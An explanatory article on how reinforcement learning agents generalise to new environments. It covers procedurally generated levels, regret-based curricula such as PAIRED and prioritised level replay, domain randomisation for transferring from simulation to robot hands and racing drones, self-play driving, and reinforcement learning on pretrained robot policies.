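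Adding randomness to the policy, as many training methods do, does not solve the problem in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be. For example, an agent should follow the route it knows in a maze like those it trained on, and explore only in an unfamiliar one. Standard methods encourage randomness without accounting for this uncertainty.

Ghosh and colleagues also built a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. It beat PPO on new levels in three of the four Procgen games they tried. With only 50 training levels in the Maze game, PPO got worse on new levels as training went on, and ended up performing below the random policy it had started with. LEEP avoided this decline, though the researchers acknowledge that a few policies only crudely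 approximate the agent's uncertainty.

This argument matters less when less uncertainty remains after training. If the robot practises in enough zoos to read 99% of new maps correctly, following the map becomes the better strategy in new zoos too.

### Similar environments can be hard to learn from

One might hope that an agent could always find a general policy efficiently if the environments were similar enough. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, proved that this depends on the kind of similarity. They began with a condition called Weak Proximity. The environments share the same states and actions, and they also meet three requirements:

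- For any action in any state, the rewards in two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$.
- The probabilities of what happens next differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$, measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event.
- At least one policy comes within $\alpha$ of the best possible return in every environment, measured from the starting state.

In their setting, an episode lasts $H$ steps and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. An older result, the Simulation Lemma, limits how much the return of a policy $\pi$ can differ between two such environments:

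$$\left|V_1(\pi) - V_2(\pi)\right| \le (\xi_r + \xi_{tr})\,H$$

Several environments can have identical transitions but different rewards. If their rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's returns over a 100-step episode differ by at most 0.01, so a policy that is good in one environment is good in all of them. If the rewards can differ by 0.01 per step, the returns can differ by as much as 1, which is the whole range of possible returns, so a policy that is good in one environment may not be good in another.

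The main theorem concerns this second situation, in which $\xi_r$ is of the order of $1/H$. Malik and colleagues construct a family of environments with identical, deterministic transitions and a policy that is optimal in all of them from the start ($\alpha = 0$). To have at least an even chance of finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's, any algorithm needs a number of queries of the order of

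$$\min\left\{|\mathcal{A}|^H,\ 2^d\right\}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe each state and action. A query means trying one action in one state. With two actions, there are 1,024 possible sequences of 10 actions, but about $10^{30}$ sequences of 100.

The theorem holds even though the learner can try any action in any state without first having to get there, can sample new environments freely, and has a fast method for finding an optimal policy in any single environment.

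Finding a policy that works across the family is hard, even though each environment is easy to solve on its own. Each environment is a tree that branches at every action, so each path through it is a different episode. Small differences in reward between environments can hide the path that is good in all of them, and the learner may have to check every path to find it. Malik and colleagues prove a similar result for environments with the same rewards but slightly different transitions. Letting the agent adapt to each new environment doesn't remove the difficulty, because preparing it to adapt faster than it could learn from scratch may itself take exponentially many queries.

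They then strengthen the third requirement to Strong Proximity, under which one policy has to be near-optimal from every state in every environment, not just from the start. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, a simple algorithm can find a good general policy. At each step, it samples many environments, estimates the best return still achievable after each action, and chooses the action with the highest average.

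Under Weak Proximity, this procedure can fail. An action may look good in every environment because each has its own good continuation, even though no single continuation is good in all of them. Strong Proximity rules this out by guaranteeing a shared good continuation from every state, so the shared policy also still works after a mistake.

The number of queries then grows only polynomially with episode length, but it can still be large. With 100 steps and two actions, the theorem's formula requires about 9 million sampled environments at each step for a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 of the best average return, even if the estimates of achievable return are exact.

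Neither result describes a typical task. The negative theorem proves that some families of similar environments are extremely hard, but not that such families are common or include mazes and platform games. Malik and colleagues designed the features in their construction to contain no information about the shared policy beyond what the learner needs to solve each environment separately. Ordinary games contain many more clues, since walls, gaps and enemies usually work the same way from one level to the next. The CoinRun agent that trained on unlimited levels learned to use such regularities without searching every possible sequence of moves.

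## Does training on more varied environments solve the problem?

Training on more varied environments solves part of the problem, because a shortcut that works in one environment usually fails in others. A maze agent that always heads for the top right corner succeeds only if the exit is there. If a generator puts each exit in a random corner, the chance that this shortcut works in every one of ten training mazes is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million.

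An agent trained on ten mazes can still learn to recognise each one and memorise its route. This gets harder as the number of mazes grows, which is probably why agents needed to train on thousands of levels in CoinRun and some of the Procgen games to do well on new ones. Researchers have therefore looked for easier ways to add variety, and for ways to choose the levels an agent learns most from.

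### Altering the images

Data augmentation gives the agent more variety without any new levels by altering the training images in ways that shouldn't affect the right action, such as shifting, cropping or recolouring them.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) used the 16 Procgen games to compare two methods that alter the training images. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, then played unseen levels. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100, mixreg, which blends pairs of training images, scored 113.8. UCB-DrAC, which learns during training which kind of alteration works best, scored 129.8.

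These gains are useful, but augmentation covers only changes someone can make by editing an image, which don't include making a maze longer. It can also hurt performance, as shifting and cropping did in KAGE-Bench. Regularisation had similarly mixed results in the altered Atari games.

### Hard levels and impossible levels

The simplest way to get new levels is to generate them at random. But randomly scattered blocks rarely form anything like a maze, so an agent can usually reach the exit by walking almost straight to it. One could instead train a second program to build levels on which the agent does badly, but that program soon learns to wall off the exit, which makes the level impossible to solve.

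Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed choosing levels by regret. Regret is the best return that any policy could achieve on a level, minus the return that the agent achieves:

$$\text{Regret}_c(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi)$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$. The following returns are invented.

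| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and open | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long and winding | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that minimises the agent's return would build the third maze, from which the agent can't learn anything, while one that maximises regret would build the second.

The trouble is that nobody knows the best possible return on a new level. Dennis and colleagues use a second agent as a stand-in. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks: the protagonist (the agent they want to end up with), the antagonist (the stand-in) and an adversary that designs the levels. Each round has four steps:

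1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the exit, then the blocks one by one.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. Reinforcement learning then updates all three.

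If the adversary walls off the exit, both agents score zero and the adversary gets no reward. Making levels as hard as possible doesn't help it either, because discounting lowers the antagonist's return on levels that take it longer to solve. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the adversary has to find a harder one, so the levels get progressively harder without anyone having to design a curriculum.

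Dennis and colleagues prove that if this contest reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can improve its result, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

The protagonist agent trained with PAIRED attempted mazes that people had designed, with five training runs and ten attempts per run. It solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained on random levels never solved either, and agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and Maze in none. The choice of training levels therefore made a clear difference, although PAIRED still failed in most attempts.

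PAIRED's weakness is that it uses the antagonist's score as a stand-in for the best possible score. If neither agent can solve a solvable level, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is for an impossible level. The adversary can also exploit differences between the two agents that are unrelated to skill. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from a car-racing game. The adversary settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove badly even on easy tracks.

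### Replaying the useful levels

Prioritised level replay, or PLR, doesn't build levels at all. An ordinary random generator supplies them, and PLR decides which ones the agent should play again:

1. At the start of an episode, the program either draws a new level or picks an old one to replay. With a fixed set of levels, replays become more common as the agent works through the set.
2. After the episode, it gives the level a score for how far the critic's predictions were from what happened.
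3. It ranks the levels by score and usually picks the next replay with a probability proportional to $(1/\text{rank})^{1/\beta}$. The Procgen experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the top level 1,024 times as likely as the second.
4. In the remaining replays (10% on Procgen), it favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, because an old score may no longer fit the current policy.

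The score for an episode of $T$ steps is the average size of the estimated advantage:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left|\hat{A}_t\right|$$

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) scores each training level by the prediction errors of the critic, the network that estimates the agent's future reward, and replays high-scoring levels more often. If the agent always fails or always succeeds on a level, the critic soon learns to predict the outcome, and the score is low. The errors stay large on levels that the agent is just beginning to solve, so PLR returns to those.

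On Procgen, PLR scored 128.3, about the same as UCB-DrAC, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100. Combining the two methods gave 176.4. Much of that average comes from large gains in two games, with the score rising from 1.7 to 10.3 in Dodgeball and from 3.7 to 14.3 in BigFish. In the median game, the combination improved the score by about 21%.

In one of the maze experiments, an agent that used PLR on 6,000 levels did better on unseen mazes than one that drew its levels evenly from all of the roughly four billion available. Most of those extra levels evidently added little.

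In their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues replaced PLR's score with estimates of regret and trained the agent only on replayed levels, using new levels just to find out their scores. This discards half the experience, but training on random levels shifts the policy towards whatever works on them, and the theory of PAIRED applies only without that shift. The modified version beat the original on mazes and on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. In the mazes, the agent had learned a general method, close to the rule of keeping a hand on the right-hand wall, instead of a collection of routes.

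### Where the estimates of regret fail

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the usual estimates measure what they are supposed to. One of them takes the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on a level, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts the critic's predictions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\right)$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the return that the critic predicts from the observation at step $t$. Both parts can be wrong. An agent that has never solved a level has an $R_{\max}$ of zero even if the level is easy for someone else, and a poor critic can produce a large difference on a level that the agent has already mastered.

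Rutherford and colleagues used a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles with a laser rangefinder, and collected 2,500 levels on which its success rate ranged from 0 to 100%. The estimate above was unrelated to whether the agent still had something to learn on a level. It rose slightly with the success rate, whereas regret should generally fall as the success rate rises. The other common estimate did a little better, but was so noisy that it also kept selecting levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect that the critic causes the problem, because the return is hard to predict when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

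The idea of regret survived the test. When the researchers gave the program the true success rates and only solvable levels, choosing levels by regret worked well. For ordinary use they proposed a simpler score, called learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

A level's learnability is 0 if the agent always or never solves it, 0.09 if the agent solves it 10% or 90% of the time, and 0.25 if the agent solves it half the time. By default, their program runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. It makes a new selection every 50 updates.

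This beat PLR and several related methods. In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar success rates over all levels, but this one did better when Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on the levels that were hardest for it. The score applies only to tasks that end in success or failure and contain no chance events. It also gives zero to a solvable level that the agent has never solved, so the agent has to learn from easier levels first.

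### Tens of millions of physics tasks

All these experiments varied one game at a time. DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the goals and rules as well as the layout of a three-dimensional world. Kinetix is a more recent attempt at this in two dimensions.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) builds every task from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters in a scene, and its goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Different arrangements of these parts can make a walking robot, a lunar lander, a pinball table or a catapult.

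A program generated tens of millions of such tasks at random and discarded those that would be solved even if the agent did nothing. Many of the rest were impossible. The agent trained with PPO for five billion steps on tasks that the program selected by learnability. In preliminary runs, selecting tasks with PLR worked no better than selecting them at random. The agent was tested on 74 human-designed tasks that it had not trained on. Matthews and colleagues sorted the test tasks into three sizes and trained a separate agent for each size.

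The agent solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones at the first attempt. On the large levels, its success rate rose slowly, with setbacks. One likely reason is that random scenes with more parts are more likely to be impossible to solve, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

General training also helped when the agent later practised one difficult level. It needed far less experience than an agent that started from scratch, and it learned some levels on which the other agent made no progress. This seems as important as the first-attempt results, since many applications allow some further training.

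Kinetix is good evidence that a single policy can learn physical skills from mostly purposeless training tasks and apply them to tasks with a purpose. But this transfer was easier because the agent received the exact position, speed and shape of every object instead of an image, and because the generator of the training tasks could, in principle, have produced any of the 74 test levels.

### What the generator leaves out

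The person who writes an environment generator decides what can vary. If the generator moves the walls of a maze but never makes the floor slippery, a billion mazes contain no more information about slippery floors than one does. Selecting training mazes more cleverly can't fix this, because selection is limited to mazes the generator can produce. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't be expected to produce robust policies if the features that vary in training don't match those that matter in the target setting, and that choosing these features well can be very difficult.

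Agents can sometimes cope with environments outside their training generator's range. The car-racing generator drew each track from at most 12 control points, too few to reproduce a real Formula One circuit. The agents still coped with those circuits because they saw only the stretch of road around the car, and most of the bends, including hairpins, also appeared in random tracks. That training would not have prepared them for an icy track.

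Widening the range of environments takes a lot of resources and makes random generation less efficient. Kinetix already produced many impossible levels with only a handful of part types. Some fields, such as driving, have a more basic difficulty. Jiang and colleagues point out that a completely faithful driving simulator would have to include realistic drivers, so building one would require solving the problem it was meant to help solve.

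### When one policy has to fit every level

Greater variety can also make a policy worse on individual levels. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a simple example. The context is either 0 or 1, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and it earns a point only if its choice differs from the context. An agent that knows the context can earn a point every time. If the context is hidden and both values are equally common, no fixed policy can average more than half a point, however many levels it trains on.

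Real tasks rarely conflict so completely, but many require some compromise. Keeping well away from a pit makes sense on a slippery floor but wastes time on a dry one. A policy that can't detect which floor it is on has to keep a distance somewhere in between.

Giving the agent memory is one solution. Suppose each episode of Biedenkapp's example lasts ten steps and the context stays the same throughout. An agent with memory can work out the context from its first reward, so it earns 9.5 points on average, compared with 5 for an agent without memory.

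DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) applied this idea on a large scale. It trained on generated tasks in a later version of XLand, with several trials at each task and a memory that carried over between trials. Exploring in the first trial could improve its results in later ones, so training rewarded exploration. On an unseen task, the agent could work out what to do within a few trials, without any change to its weights. This addresses the weakness that Ghosh and colleagues found in DQN, which kept repeating the same wrong guess. But the agent also learns how to explore from its training tasks, so it still depends on which tasks the generator produced.

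The other approach is to tell the agent the context, most commonly by adding numbers such as the friction or the robot's weight to its observations. Biedenkapp notes that this helps some algorithms more than others and can require quite different training settings. Alternatives include a second network that generates the policy's weights from the context, and a version of Dreamer that feeds the context into its world model. The Dreamer variant did better out of distribution than agents that received the context as an extra observation or trained on random variations without it.

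Biedenkapp argues that researchers still define context too narrowly. A robot can't change gravity, but its actions change its battery charge during an episode. Some contexts aren't physical, such as the speed limit that applies once a self-driving car leaves Germany. His position paper offers a research programme rather than a tested method. In practice, someone also has to know which facts to measure. And if friction is far outside the training range, even an accurate measurement gives the network one more unfamiliar input.

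### Ignoring what doesn't matter

One can also try to make the agent discard most of its information rather than give it more. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyses this idea with a version of the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves on an endless grid without knowing its position. After each step it is told only "warm" if it moved closer to the goal or "cold" if it didn't. It starts at most three steps from the goal in training and much further away in the test.

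An agent that treats every sequence of moves and answers as a separate situation fails in the test. With four moves and two answers, each step has eight possibilities, so there are more than a billion ten-step sequences, and almost none of them came up in training. But the agent only needs to keep track of which of eight directions to move in, and it can practise all eight close to the goal. A policy based on these eight abstract states works at any distance from the goal.

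Mustakim and Lehnert derive an upper limit on the return an agent loses in the larger task, and show how using fewer abstract states can lower that loss. The abstraction must still distinguish situations that need different actions, or the agent will do badly everywhere. The analysis gives a precise account of one kind of extrapolation, which is rare in this field, but it assumes that the agent already has a suitable abstraction. How the agent could learn one from experience is still an open question, and the hot-and-cold game is far simpler than anything in Procgen.

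*Robust Successor Features* separates the parts of a task that can change. The method builds on successor features, which record what a policy leads to rather than how much it earns. Suppose that a policy takes five steps on average and ends at a prize worth 1 point in 90% of episodes and at a penalty of 1 point in the rest. If each step costs 0.02, its value (without discounting) is

$$0.9 - 0.1 - 5 \times 0.02 = 0.7$$

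If the cost per step rises to 0.2, the same record gives a value of −0.2, and the agent can compare its options again without new training. This works only as long as actions have the same effects as before. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, add a second set of weights for how the environment responds:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbf{p}^{\top}\, \tau(s,a)\, \mathbf{w}$$

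Here $\mathbf{w}$ describes the rewards and $\mathbf{p}$ the transition probabilities, while the network learns $\tau$, which all the tasks share. The full version of $\tau$ also depends on the policy the agent is evaluating. If the rewards or the transitions change, the agent puts new weights into the formula. When it reuses what it learned under other transitions, the result is exact only for the first step. The researchers prove a limit on the error, and this limit grows with the difference between the two environments.

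Their test used a three-by-four grid with one prize, one penalty and a chance of slipping sideways. The agent trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step cost, and the test covered 620. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method that adapts only to changes in reward. A version trained on changes in slipperiness alone reached 91.3%, so most of the advantage seems to come from adapting to changes in slipperiness.

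Nearly all of the 620 test combinations lay between the four training ones, so the tests mostly measured interpolation, the easiest kind of generalisation. Nikulski and colleagues also gave the agent the true values of $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ for each test, along with the features that these weights multiply. A robot with a camera would have to learn such features itself, which the researchers leave to future work.

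## How well do policies trained in simulation work on real machines?

A physics simulator also generates training environments, but none exactly matches the real machine, which acts as the test level. Loon's balloon controller and the plasma controller in Lausanne worked despite this difference. For other machines, the outcome depends on what the simulator gets wrong and how well training prepares the policy for those errors.

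### Where simulators go wrong

Researchers call the differences between a simulator and a real machine the simulation-to-reality gap. Some are mechanical, since real joints have friction and play that a simulator only approximates. Real machines also react with a delay. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than a metre in 40 milliseconds, so a policy that learned to fly with instant reactions will turn too late. Real sensors add noise and drift, and rendered images don't look quite like camera images.

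*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI dealt with all of these problems at once. When the team sent the same commands to a real robot hand and a simulated copy, the finger joints moved visibly differently. Improving the simulated tendons helped, but a Rubik's Cube is harder to model than a hand because its pieces rub against each other, give slightly under pressure and snap into line, and how easily they do so varies from cube to cube.

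The team measured the effect of appearance by training a network to estimate the cube's orientation from rendered images from three cameras, both with and without random changes to lighting, materials, backgrounds and camera positions.

| Training images | Error in simulation | Error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed appearance | 4.0° | 128.8° |
| Randomised appearance | 6.5° | 7.8° |

The network with the lower error in simulation did no better in reality than guessing orientations at random, which gives an average error of about 126°.

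### Domain randomisation

Randomising the images is one half of domain randomisation, and randomising the physics is the other. In the terms of a contextual MDP, the context $\lambda$ is a list of simulator settings that the policy can't see. For each new simulated environment, the program draws every setting from its own range:

$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H)$$

Here $U$ is a uniform distribution between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$. For the robot hand, the settings included the size and mass of the cube, friction, gravity, the delay before an action takes effect and the play in the motors. The program drew one part of the sensor noise at the start of each episode, like the error of a badly calibrated sensor, and drew the other part again at every step.

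OpenAI's policy had to infer the settings that mattered, such as the cube's weight, from how the cube responded. By the end of training, the simulated cube could weigh anything from 36 to 158 grams, so the same push could accelerate one cube four times as much as another. The policy had a memory, so it could adjust after the first few movements instead of handling every cube the same way. During training, only the critic received the exact, noise-free state.

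Somebody still has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the real machine may lie outside them, and if they are too wide from the start, the policy takes much longer to learn. In an earlier project with the same type of hand, OpenAI had tuned the ranges manually over several months. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this with an automatic procedure:

1. Each range begins as a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
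2. The program picks one setting, fixes it at one end of its range and draws the others as usual.
3. It runs the policy and records how many goals the policy reaches.
4. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it extends the range at that end by a small step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it pulls the range in.

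Ordinary training episodes run alongside these tests, so the ranges widen only as fast as the policy learns to handle them. Gravity in simulation ended up varying between 6 and 14 m/s², although it is always 9.8 for the real hand.

The team first tested this on an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 times. A policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand. One trained for just as long with automatic widening averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The simulated scores were measured on the manual ranges, and anyone choosing a policy by them would have chosen the one that did worse on the real hand.

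The researchers also reran the policy from their earlier project. It had originally averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 after they modified the hand. The task and the type of robot were the same, so even fairly small hardware changes can apparently undo a successful transfer.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

An ordinary solver program calculated which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the moves with one hand. The researchers tested each policy ten times on the same random scramble, which required 26 quarter turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 steps. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as difficult as solving it.

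| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months (best policy) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

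The 20% is two successes out of ten, with a modified cube that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full scramble. Most cubes need fewer than 26 turns, so this was a hard test, but the hand was still far from solving the puzzle reliably.

Small errors add up over many steps, as they do in mazes. If each step were independent and equally likely to succeed, completing 43 steps 20% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step.

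Training the best policy took about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The fair comparison is between the two policies that trained for two weeks, and both did badly on the cube. The later improvement came from both wider ranges and much more training, so the results on the block are better evidence that automatic widening itself helps.

There is good evidence that the policy learned to infer the physics. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds each. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. They also trained a separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were right over 80% of the time once the policy had handled the cube for a while. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50 to 60%, and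 guessing would give 50%. Mass probably matters less for this task because the hand turns the cube slowly.

On the real robot, the policy still managed several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. They didn't measure how much worse it did, so these demonstrations show that it could tolerate some surprises, but not how reliably. OpenAI produced all of these results on its own equipment.

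### Drone racing with a measured gap

Engineers can measure how the real machine differs from the simulator instead of randomising the physics. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues did this for Swift, a racing drone developed at the University of Zurich and Intel (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). They trained a policy with PPO in simulation, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The policy then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position.

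The recordings showed two kinds of error. The drone's estimates of its own position drifted partly at random, so the team built a model that generates new drift of the same kind. The errors in the simulated motion were mostly repeatable, so the simulator could correct them using the five most similar recorded moments. The team added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy a little longer.

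Swift raced three human champions on a track designed by a professional pilot. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the opponent, which Swift couldn't perceive, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. The developers reported these results themselves, but results are much harder to inflate when racing outside champions on real hardware than on a simulated benchmark.

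In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared how Swift, a policy trained under idealised conditions, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed route handled changed conditions. All four could fly the track with simplified physics and perfect information about the drone's position. With more realistic physics or noisier position estimates, Swift lost a little time and the other three couldn't finish a lap.

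This doesn't show that measurement is generally better than randomisation. The researchers acknowledge that Swift had real flight data that the other methods lacked. The noise in the test also came from the same model that Swift had trained with. When the researchers gave the other methods this noise model, all of them got further around the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

The corrections are also specific to one drone, one set of sensors and one track. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the track looks different from how it did in training, for example because the lighting has changed. Human pilots cope with such changes. They can also keep flying after a full-speed crash if the drone still works, which the team had not trained Swift to do. Like Swift, the pilots had prepared for this track, practising on it for a week, but only they could have transferred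 most of their skill to another one.

### Self-play on the road

Self-play can supply the traffic for a driving simulator, even though driving isn't a contest, with every car running a copy of the same policy. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way at Apple, using a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy covered 1.6 billion km in ten days of training, at 42 years of simulated driving per hour, or about 10,000 years in total.

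The policy trained on artificial maps, without any human driving data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it on three outside benchmarks: CARLA, a driving simulator, and nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which use recordings of real traffic. They report that it beat the previous best results on all three. This is strong evidence that the policy generalises to new maps and traffic, because the specialised systems it beat could have trained on data from each benchmark.

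Gigaflow's robustness probably comes from varied traffic as well as from the amount of practice. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested policies trained by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, both among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by a simple car-following formula. More training did not close the performance gap between the two kinds of traffic. Gigaflow varied the rewards so that cars trained with different priorities and drove in different styles, and the paper credits this with making Gigaflow's policy robust.

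*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) is a partial check of Gigaflow's results by an outside group at the University of Tartu. The group trained policies in a similar way, but with a different type of network and the map of a real city. Their policies did worse than Gigaflow's on CARLA and on Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's data. The reward caused some of the failures. It gave the cars no reason to stop at stop signs, and they learned to exploit it at traffic lights. Because the group changed both the network and the maps, their results don't refute the original ones, but they suggest that the method is hard to reproduce from the general idea alone.

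None of these results shows that the policy can drive a real car. Gigaflow gives the policy exact information about its surroundings, which hardly any on-board sensors can supply, as *Pictura* (2026) points out. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this by training a policy to drive from images and then adapting its perception to real images. This brings self-play closer to use in a real car, though the policy was still tested on benchmarks and not on public roads.

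A driving policy trained only with copies of itself may also follow conventions that human drivers don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this one of the main challenges for real-world use, and rewards the policy for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, instead add a small amount of human driving data to self-play.

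The headline safety figure for Gigaflow's policy, an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, comes only from simulation. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The human rate varies more than thirtyfold with the setting and perhaps with which crashes count, so it is hard to compare with a simulated figure.

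### Robots that start from demonstrations

Training a robot arm from scratch for every object would be very slow, so many developers now start with a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model first learns by imitating demonstrations of many tasks, so a new policy built on it can often make a reasonable attempt before any reinforcement learning.

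One such model is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that it had high success rates at household tasks in real homes, but adds that the company chose the conditions and reported the results itself, and that nobody has independently reproduced them. Any generality π0.5 showed in those homes came from its pretraining, not from trial and error.

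Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning in a later model, which it describes in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025). The method, RECAP, first trains a policy and a value function on demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the value function is used to judge each part of an attempt by its estimated advantage:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} r_{t+j} + V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the robot loses one point per move and the value function predicts that a task will take another 40 moves. If the prediction falls to 25 after ten moves, the advantage is $-10 - 25 + 40 = 5$, because the robot is five moves ahead of the original prediction. RECAP labels moves as good if their advantage exceeds a threshold and as bad otherwise. The policy learns to imitate both kinds with their labels, so developers can later prompt it with the "good" label. This lets the robot learn from failed attempts and improve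 on its demonstrations.

The evaluation of π\*0.6 is also the company's own. Whether practice also helps with tasks the robot hasn't practised needs a separate test.

### Does practice carry over to new objects?

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in simulation. Starting from π0.5, the researchers trained a policy to pick up household objects with a robot arm. Each task was one object in one scene, and the largest training set had 144 tasks: 12 objects, each in 12 scenes. They tested the policy on familiar objects in new scenes, and on six objects it had never practised with.

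They compared three ways of learning from practice:

- Imitation of successes. The policy trains further on its own successful attempts.
- Ranking. The policy stays as it is, but a newly trained critic picks the best of 32 movements that the policy proposes.
- Policy improvement with a critic. The policy learns to produce movements that the critic rates highly, using a method called OGPO.

| Test | Pretrained policy | Best result after reinforcement learning |
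|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | about 30% | over 70% |
| New scenes, familiar objects | about 30% | about 88% |
| New objects | about 29% | about 68% |

The first figure in the last column is a lower bound because, with several training tasks, OGPO beat imitation of successes by 43 to 50 percentage points, and imitation did better than the pretrained policy's 30%. The other two figures are the pretrained policy's success rates plus the largest reported gains, 58 and 39 points.

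Pretraining therefore accounted for about 30%, and reinforcement learning more than doubled that, even for new objects. But the two contributions aren't really separate, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks at which π0.5 already had some success. With ranking, the pretrained policy still proposes every movement, and reinforcement learning only improves the choice among them, though this can help a lot. If each proposal had an independent 10% chance of being good, at least one of 32 would be good about 97% of the time.

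The gains depended on varied practice. After training on a single task, the policy got worse at picking up new objects. Practising with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with other objects, but practising with eight objects improved results on new objects and new scenes.

Success with new objects also depended on how closely they resembled familiar ones. Forks and knives became much easier once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grasp. The ranking method's success rate with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% after bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers were added to the training set. OGPO had the best average but succeeded with wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the pretrained policy, so it had lost some of the ability gained in pretraining.

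Korniak and colleagues tried imitation and ranking on LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks have less in common. Training on up to 64 tasks did not improve the policy on 25 unseen ones, which often needed quite different movements and had different goals. Imitating successes made the policy clearly worse on the unseen tasks, while ranking did little harm.

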